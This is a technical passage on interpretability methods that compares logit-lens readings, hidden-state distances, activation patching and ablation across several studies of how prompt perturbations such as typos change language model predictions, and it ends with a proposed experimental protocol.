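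The ambiguous words were further apart than the control at every layer, so word order alone cannot explain their distance. The control's distance also rose in the middle layers and fell in the late ones, so that pattern is not specific to ambiguous words. Unlike most of the ambiguous pairs, the reordered sentences share all their words, so a stricter control would use "bank" in the same sense in two unrelated sentences.

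*Beyond Logits* (2026) found a similar pattern when it added noise to the images given to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 32-layer model that accepts images and text. The cosine similarity between the clean and noisy runs fell to 0.59 around layer 18 and then partly recovered. The distance between runs does not always peak in the middle layers, however. Labiosa and colleagues found that the distance caused by typing errors grew with depth in three models and shrank in two.

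### Different kinds of edit

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of edit to 300 Wikipedia passages. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Small. Text difference is the number of single edits needed to turn one generated continuation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Prediction loss is the average $-\ln p$ of the tokens that actually come next, and it was 3.92 on the clean text.

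| Edit | Text difference, 5% edited | Text difference, 30% edited | Loss, 5% edited | Loss, 30% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Typing errors | 0.514 | 0.796 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 0.577 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.421 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.111 | 0.387 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

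Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens raised the loss most when the perturbation rate was 30%. The same rate can disrupt the text more when applied to characters than to tokens, because changing 5% of the characters alters about 23% of five-letter words.

CKA between hidden states was lowest for random characters and typing errors and comparatively high for shuffled tokens. Chan and colleagues warn against attributing this entirely to differences in representation. If a typo splits one token into two, every later token moves one place, so CKA compares vectors of different words. Cutting both texts to 128 tokens gives the matrices the same shape but does not realign the tokens. Of the six edits, only random tokens and shuffling reliably preserve the token count, and shuffling still puts different words in the same positions.

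Before this paper, Liu had reported position-by-position cosine similarities for GPT-2 Small in a blog post, *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*. When half the tokens were perturbed, similarity was roughly 0.60 to 0.70 for random tokens and 0.80 to 0.85 for shuffling. For random tokens, similarity dropped most sharply around layers 6 and 7 of 12. Random characters had already lowered similarity to about 0.7 in the early layers, but this figure also reflects misaligned positions.

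Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, separate the effect of a typo from that of the token split it causes. For example, the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", so they also run the correct word split into "y" and "oung". They looked for neurons that responded more strongly to the typo than to the correct word, whether whole or split. These neurons were common in the middle layers of every model, but also in the early layers of Gemma 2 and the late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so even with this control, the effect of a typo has no single characteristic depth.

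In another test, Chan and colleagues avoided the problem of matching positions by replacing the same tokens either at random or with words chosen to increase GPT-2's loss. At a 30% replacement rate, the chosen words raised the loss to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random ones. They also lowered CKA further, which means they changed the hidden states more.

### How far a typo's effect reaches

*Latent Undertow* measured the angle between the clean and perturbed vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the token containing the typo, edits that kept the number of tokens the same rotated the vector by 43° to 56° on average (a cosine distance of 0.27 to 0.44). The vector's length barely changed. The rotation showed no systematic trend across the four depths measured in each model. Within about ten tokens of the typo, it fell below 15% of its original size.

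Kaplan and colleagues found that the intended word often becomes readable in the middle layers, which seems to conflict with the absence of a depth trend. However, the typos they studied usually split the word, and a vector can contain the intended word while still differing in other ways.

These are the rotations that *Latent Undertow* reports at the end of the user's message, in layer 31 of Llama:

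| Edit | Tokens before the readout | Rotation at the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Question mark replaced by full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark replaced by slash | 1 | 26.4° |
| Different prompts | – | 34.6° |

Reading at or just after the edited word mostly measures the change in spelling or punctuation. A comparison of answers works better with at least ten tokens of identical text between the edit and the readout position. The same study tested this on a detector of malicious prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, several small typing errors reduced its detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. With about 30 fixed tokens added after the message and the detector retrained to read at the end of them, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 98.7%.

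The token whose hidden state is compared should also be the same in both runs. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) compared the last-token vectors of a set of prompts with and without a question mark at the end. The similarity between prompts fell from 1.0 to 0.6 over the layers with the question mark, and rose from 0.0 to 0.6 without it. This is probably because the prompts with a question mark all end in the same token, so their last-token vectors start out nearly identical. Comparing a question that ends in "?" with one that does not would therefore show a large distance in the early layers simply because the last tokens differ.

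### Using the two measures together

A large difference between hidden states doesn't always change the answer. *Latent Undertow* asked Llama for the capital of "Crance", and the vector at the end of the message rotated by 44.2°, more than the average difference between unrelated prompts. Llama pointed out the probable typo and still answered "Paris".

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) found that tiny numerical changes in the early layers either vanish or grow rapidly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that gradually moving the vector after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's barely changed the output until the vector crossed a boundary, where the output changed sharply. A cosine distance of 0.1 may therefore matter for one prompt and not for another.

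Hidden states are best for testing whether the edit has affected the readout position, and decoded predictions are best for testing whether that effect changes the decoded tokens. Suppose that, with the remark about Lyon, the cosine distance at the last token exceeds the range for harmless edits from layer 9 onwards, but the top-1 token changes permanently only at layer 22. The remark has then affected the hidden state by layer 9, 13 layers before the lens shows a lasting change in the top answer. If the top-1 token changes while the distance stays within the harmless range, the clean run's top token probably had only a small lead over the runner-up.

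## Interventions that test whether the layer matters

Logit lens readings and hidden-state distances show where two runs differ, but not whether the difference at that layer changes the answer. Researchers usually test this with activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into the other while the model runs. Patching often restores the answer at different layers from those where the predictions diverge, although part of this mismatch comes from how the experiments are set up.

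### How activation patching works

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to the clean prompt and "Lyon" to the perturbed one. Patching layer $\ell$ takes four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the residual vectors after layer $\ell$.
2. Run the perturbed prompt as far as layer $\ell$.
3. Replace its vectors at one or more token positions with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output returns to "Paris".

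Repeating this for every layer gives a curve. If $d$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Lyon", the recovery at layer $\ell$ is

$$R_\ell = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{perturbed}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{perturbed}}}.$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If $d$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the perturbed run and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. Counting restored answers would treat this patch as a complete success, because "Paris" is ahead again. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends including a continuous measure such as the logit difference.

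They also distinguish the two directions of copying. Copying clean vectors into the perturbed run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying perturbed vectors into the clean run tests whether the clean vectors were necessary. The results can differ when two token positions each carry enough information to produce "Paris", because restoring either one brings the answer back but corrupting only one leaves it unchanged.

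Patching experiments need an upper and a lower baseline. For the upper baseline, patching clean activations into every layer at once should reproduce the clean answer. If it doesn't, the procedure is faulty. For the lower baseline, patching in random noise measures how often the clean answer returns after an arbitrary disturbance, which may happen when the answer changed by only a narrow margin.

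Misaligned tokens are a common reason for a low ceiling. When two prompts differ in length, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, copies vectors by position number up to the end of the shorter prompt. Each vector copied after an inserted token therefore goes to a different word.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that activation patching can lead to different conclusions depending on how the input is corrupted and which metric is used. They recommend replacing tokens with similar ones, because other corruptions, such as added noise, may push the model into states it never normally enters. Comparing two ordinary prompts already avoids that problem.

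### The choice of position shapes the curve

For two prompts with the same number of tokens and a single predicted token, much of the result follows from which vectors one replaces:

| Vectors replaced | In early layers | In late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Edited tokens | Restores the answer | Little effect, because other tokens already hold the information |
| Readout position | Little effect, because attention brings the edit's effect in again | Restores the answer, always at the last layer |
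| All positions | Restores the answer | Restores the answer |

In the *MicroLens* experiment with "Russia" and "Japan", patching the edited token stopped working after layer 21. The first divergence layer is measured at the readout position, so the matching test is to patch that position.

Early patches have a built-in advantage when a model writes out its reasoning, because each generated token attends to the prompt at every layer. If one replaces all the prompt's vectors after layer 20, attention in layers 1 to 20 still uses information from the perturbed prompt, whereas replacing them after layer 1 means that nearly everything that follows comes from the clean prompt.

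### Patching at or near the last layer

Wang and colleagues patched the layer where the KL divergence between prompts with and without a user's opinion was highest. They report this as layer 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the state from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced agreement with the user by 36% in Llama. Copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

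Llama has 32 layers, so if "layer 32" means the output of the last one, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. Copying the other run's vector into the answer position must then produce the other run's answer, whatever caused it.

Both patching results look like an exchange of final answers. Without patching, Llama agreed 46% to 49% of the time with users who described their expertise, about the same as the 47% that patching induced. If the 36% drop is in percentage points and started from a similar level, about 11% agreement remained. A model that answers two-thirds of plain questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options would also choose the user's wrong option about 11% of the time.

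Qwen has 28 layers, so a patch at layer 27 leaves at most one layer to run. A patch at layers 16 to 19 in Llama, where the scores for the two answers separate, would be more informative because it would show whether the vector at that depth already determines the answer.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* did patch every layer. Scott and colleagues swapped the vector at an ambiguous word between sentences in which the word has the same position, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They then measured how many of the ten highest-ranked next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from. The results for words with unrelated meanings, with both directions of swapping, were:

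| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The pairs were selected to have an overlap below 0.4 before any swap, so the early-layer patches may have had almost no effect. The high overlap in the late layers is mostly expected, since few layers remain to change the prediction.

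The useful evidence comes from the middle layers, where the vector at the word already determined most of the top predictions even though much of the network still had to run. The hidden states were also furthest apart there. The late peak in KL divergence therefore doesn't mark where the model first distinguishes the two meanings.

### Where typing errors do their damage

Labiosa and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which layer is responsible when a small change to the text makes a model fail. They measured where the hidden states differ most, where patching restores the answer, and where a small trainable module can repair the fault. Their main test used math problems from GSM8K with typing errors, simulated scanning errors, altered spacing or capitals, speech-like substitutions, and homophones.

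To compare hidden states, they averaged the vectors over all tokens in each run and took the cosine distance between the averages. Averaging allows comparison of prompts of different lengths, but the result describes the whole prompt rather than the readout position.

The five models fell into two groups. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the distance was large in the early layers and shrank by a fifth to three-fifths by the last layer. Labiosa and colleagues call this pattern spike-and-suppress. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance started small and grew with depth, which they call late accumulation. At most about 5% of the initial distance disappeared in these models, except with homophones.

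Late accumulation was stronger in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the average distance in the last third of the layers was 1.59 times that in the first third for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.90 times for the 7-billion model and 4.10 times for the 14-billion model. The shape of the curve barely changed across three sets of tasks in the two models tested, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the task.

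A larger distance did not mean more failures. With three further kinds of typing error, the distance at the last layer was about five times as large in Llama-3 as in Phi-3.5, but Llama-3 kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%.

Patching gave a different layer-by-layer pattern from the distances. Labiosa and colleagues put clean states into runs that had failed and counted how many answers became correct. They treated a model's results as confirmed only if patching every layer restored at least 80% of the answers.

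| | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs patched | 50 | 100 |
| Ceiling, all layers patched | 100% | 90% |
| Layers where a single patch works best | 1–8 | 1, with some benefit up to 8 |
| Rank correlation between distance and recovery | −0.88 | −0.72 |

In Phi-3.5, failing and successful runs had similar distances up to about layer 14. They became distinguishable at layers 20 to 27 and differed most at layers 28 to 32. In the other models, the separation was also clearest in deep layers. Searching for the fault where failures are most visible would therefore lead to layers about 20 past the depth where patching works best.

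The negative correlations are too weak as evidence to support the reported significance of p < 0.001. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation rests on only three to five independent observations. Five observations have 120 possible orderings, so even a perfectly reversed ranking has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017.

The correlation for Phi-3.5 is also hard to reconcile with the description of its curve. If both distance and recovery are highest in the early layers, they should be positively correlated. Perhaps the distance falls sharply just after the embedding and later rises again.

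Successful early patching also does not prove that the early layers cause the failure. The models wrote out their reasoning, so if the patches covered the whole prompt, those at the earliest layers also corrected most of what the generated tokens later attended to. Labiosa and colleagues do not specify which positions they replaced.

Results from Qwen2.5-14B add to the doubt. The model passed the ceiling test with 85%. Single patches restored an average of 73.1% of failed answers in the first third of its 48 layers, 71.1% in the middle third, and 42.3% in the last third. The best layer was 23, near the middle. However, random patches restored 20.5%, so part of the recovery did not depend on the clean state.

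This study measures averaged hidden states rather than decoded tokens at one position, so it does not directly test the first divergence layer. But it does show that failures can become easy to detect well past the depth at which restoring the clean state would have prevented them. The same can happen with the logit lens, as in the earlier two-layer example.

### Flips that patching could and couldn't undo

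Han and colleagues applied patching to the first 60 flips from each of their three models. At each layer, they replaced the vectors at the token positions where the original and altered problems differed. Patching restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 cases in Llama-3-8B, three in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

The paper calls the Llama failures localized because most could be undone at specific layers. It labels Mistral's failures distributed and Qwen's entangled. It suggests that the edit's effect passes through a bottleneck in Llama but spreads through redundant pathways in the other two models.

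The low numbers for Mistral and Qwen may instead reflect a problem with the patching. When an edit leaves the number of tokens unchanged, the two runs initially differ only at the edited tokens. Replacing the vectors at those tokens with the clean run's vectors in an early layer therefore makes the two runs almost identical. The clean answer should then return, even if the edit's effect would have spread widely in later layers.

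Name swaps caused about 62 of Qwen's 195 flips, and many of these swaps presumably kept the token count the same. If the 60 patched flips included such cases, it would be surprising that none recovered. Misaligned tokens or a fault in how the patch worked during generation could explain the lack of recoveries.

The ceiling tests by Labiosa and colleagues make this more plausible. Patching every layer restored only 67% of the answers in the same Qwen model and at most 65% in the next version of Mistral, where results varied widely between runs. Both fell below the 80% requirement. Llama-3-8B passed with 90% and is also the only model whose failures Han and colleagues found to be localized.

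Han and colleagues report no ceiling or floor. The other study's ceilings of 65% and 67% would not by themselves explain recoveries of 5% and 0%, but the two studies used different edits and possibly different positions. Until someone repeats the experiment with both a ceiling and a floor, the labels "distributed" and "entangled" may describe where patching failed rather than how the models fail.

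Han and colleagues also removed one attention module or MLP at a time by setting its output to zero. For each component type, they counted a flip as recovered if removing the component at one or more layers restored the answer.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean first divergence layer of flips | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Mean first layer where removing attention works | 11.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
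| Mean first layer where removing an MLP works | 14.9 | 8.0 | 3.9 |

In Llama and Qwen, removing a component first worked several layers before the average layer of first divergence, but in Mistral it first worked after that layer. The layer of first divergence was therefore not a consistent guide to where removing one would help.

Like the first divergence layer, these depths can easily be determined by chance, because only the earliest success counts. If each of 32 layers independently had a 2% chance of accidental recovery, 48% of flips would recover at one or more layers. The measured shares for Mistral and Qwen were between 35% and 48%.

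The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" also rests on small differences. Removing attention recovered 27 Mistral flips, and removing MLPs recovered 21. For Qwen, the counts were 24 and 29. Differences of six and five cases out of 60 are about one standard error if we treat the counts as independent.

### Removing attention heads from the late layers

Halawi and colleagues have better evidence that a specific set of components causes the effect the lens shows. They removed parts of the network that come after the depth where accuracy with correct examples diverges from accuracy with false ones. The table gives accuracy with false labels, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

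| Model | Unchanged | Late attention removed | Late MLPs removed | All late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

Removing all late layers is the same calculation as a lens reading, so it is not an independent test. Removing only the attention modules or only the MLPs from those layers is more informative. In GPT-J, removing the attention modules gave almost all of the improvement, while removing the MLPs gave almost none. In GPT-NeoX, none of the removals had a clear effect.

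Halawi and colleagues then looked for attention heads that copy false labels from earlier examples. Suppose the prompt labels several vegetables "sport" and ends with "beet". A head that copies the false label would attend mainly to the labels of the earlier vegetables. They scored each head by its attention to the labels of earlier same-class items, minus its average attention per class to the labels of the other classes.

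*Overthinking the Truth* chose the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, then removed them on 14 other datasets. This reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with false examples and sometimes widened the gap.

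On the toy dataset, the chosen heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of heads, the average was −0.04. The heads' scores also started to rise around the depth where the lens showed accuracy diverging. In GPT-J, the lens therefore pointed to roughly the right part of the network.

Most of the gap remained after the removal, so other components must contribute to it. Halawi and colleagues also note that setting a head's output to zero can put the model in an unusual state if that output is normally far from zero. Replacing the output with its average value would reduce this problem.

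### A disturbance with a known starting layer

In most experiments, nobody knows when an edit's effect reaches the readout position, so it is hard to tell how late the lens detects it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five sentences and, after layer 2, added a vector representing a concept to the tokens of one sentence. The prompt asked the model which sentence they had altered.

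At layer 3, attention from the prompt's last token increased more to the altered sentence than to any other sentence, in all 32 attention heads and every trial. The lens readings at the last token improved much more slowly. The top prediction among the five possible answers was the right sentence in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing.

The disturbance had therefore already affected the last token's computation at layer 3, while the lens did not reach its highest accuracy until about layer 20. Attention had already picked out the altered sentence at layer 3, but the model may have converted that into a sentence number only in the following layers, so the gap does not show that the lens missed an answer already present at layer 3.

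Adding the vector at a later layer made the model less accurate. In a version with ten sentences, the model found the right sentence in up to 88% of cases when the researchers added the vector at layer 2, but accuracy fell to chance or below when they added it at layers 11 to 20. Too few layers then remained to pass on and use the information. The added vector also faded with depth, as the altered run's hidden states moved back towards those of the normal run.

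An added vector is a more artificial disturbance than an edit to the prompt, and this test covers only one model. The study also gives a reason to be cautious about any intervention. When Hahami and colleagues asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, strong early injections made it answer "yes" more often, but they had the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all settings, so the apparent detection was a general bias towards "yes".

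### Repairing the model at the chosen layer

Labiosa and colleagues tested whether the layers that patching identifies are good places for a permanent repair. They trained adapters, small modules that adjust the existing computation, on problems with typos. Each adapter covered about five neighbouring layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on altered problems, in percentage points. Layers are counted from 0.

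| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that adapters do the most harm at the layers identified by the diagnostics. Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, but adapters at layers 0 to 4 did only moderate harm, and the worst results came from somewhat deeper layers. Llama's worst window in the table overlaps with the layers identified by patching, but a later set of adapters did even more damage at layers 10 to 14, a loss of 12.2 points. A different diagnostic, based on the model's weights, had ranked Qwen's worst window as the most promising.

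Their explanation is that an early adapter disturbs every later layer, even on clean prompts. They confirmed that the earliest adapters caused the largest total disturbance. If that fully explained the harm, adapters in layers 0 to 4 should have been the most harmful, but they weren't. The harm also nearly disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where the model writes only a short answer.

Patching is also a different task from repair, because a patch supplies the exact clean vector for one prompt, while an adapter has to learn a correction that works on every prompt, including prompts that need no correction.

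Han and colleagues calculated the average difference between hidden states on the original and altered problems at each layer, and used it to correct the model. This recovered 12.2% of flips in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. By comparison, patching Llama with the exact vectors had restored 71.7% of the 60 flips tested. Fine-tuning layers 3 to 5 recovered 11.3% of Llama's flips, although the predictions first diverged at layer 13 on average.

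Han and colleagues take the order of the three models as support for their labels. But the difference between Llama and Qwen is less than two standard errors, and the figures cover only recovered flips, so they don't show how many correct answers the repairs broke.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 144 descriptions of patients who needed urgent attention. The model recognised the urgency in 65 and missed it in 79. They used the logit lens to track the rank of words such as "emergency" and "ambulance". The recognised and missed cases differed most at layer 22, so the researchers moved the model's state at that layer towards the average for recognised cases. At the strength they report in detail, this corrected six missed cases but made the model miss six it had previously recognised.

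At nearby layer 23, chosen with a trained classifier, the same kind of correction fixed five cases and broke five at strength 1, but fixed 19 and broke four at strength 10. Layer 22 may therefore have been a reasonable choice, and the intervention there too weak. A random direction at strength 1 fixed seven cases, so fixing five or six at that strength is no evidence of a useful repair. The experiment also compared different patients rather than clean and perturbed versions of the same prompt.

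The limit on answer length can also distort such tests. With a limit of 100 tokens, one of the repairs by Labiosa and colleagues appeared to raise Phi-3.5's accuracy by 7.3 points, but with 512 tokens it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The shorter limit had cut off longer solutions before the final answer, which favoured versions of the model that wrote less.

### A protocol that combines the lens with patching

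The following procedure tests whether a divergence layer matters for the answer:

1. Use prompts with the same number of tokens and the edit in the same place. Include harmless edits as a control. If the model writes out its reasoning, supply the same text to both runs.
2. Use the logit lens to find the first and sustained divergence layers at the readout position.
3. Patch clean vectors into the perturbed run at the readout position, one layer at a time, and record the recovery in the logit difference. Then patch in the opposite direction.
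4. Repeat the patching at the edited tokens, to see how long the answer still depends on them.
5. Patch every layer and position at once for the ceiling, and patch noise of similar size for the floor. Draw no conclusions about localization if the ceiling is below a limit set in advance, such as 80%.
6. Compare the layer where recovery at the readout position reaches one half with the divergence layers.

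Suppose the perturbed prompt contains the remark about Lyon and the clean prompt contains a remark about the weather with the same number of tokens. With invented numbers for a 32-layer model, the results might be:

| After layer | Clean top-1 | Perturbed top-1 | Recovery, remark patched | Recovery, readout patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | the | a | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 12 | Paris | Paris | 0.55 | 0.40 |
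| 16 | Paris | Paris | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 22 | Paris | Lyon | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 32 (output) | Paris | Lyon | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Among the layers shown, the first mismatch is at layer 4, but patching the readout position there has almost no effect, so this mismatch is probably accidental. The lasting mismatch appears by layer 22. However, patching the same position at layer 16 recovers 85% of the logit difference, even though the lens shows "Paris" in both runs at that layer. Most of the remark's effect must therefore have reached the readout position between layers 4 and 16, and the lens shows it only later.

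If the lens instead showed a lasting mismatch at layer 12 and patching the readout position worked only from layer 20, the perturbed vector at layer 12 might already favour "Lyon" while attention kept bringing in the remark's effect. Patching the perturbed vector into the clean run at layer 12 would help test this. If the clean run then answered "Lyon", the difference at layer 12 would be enough to change the answer.
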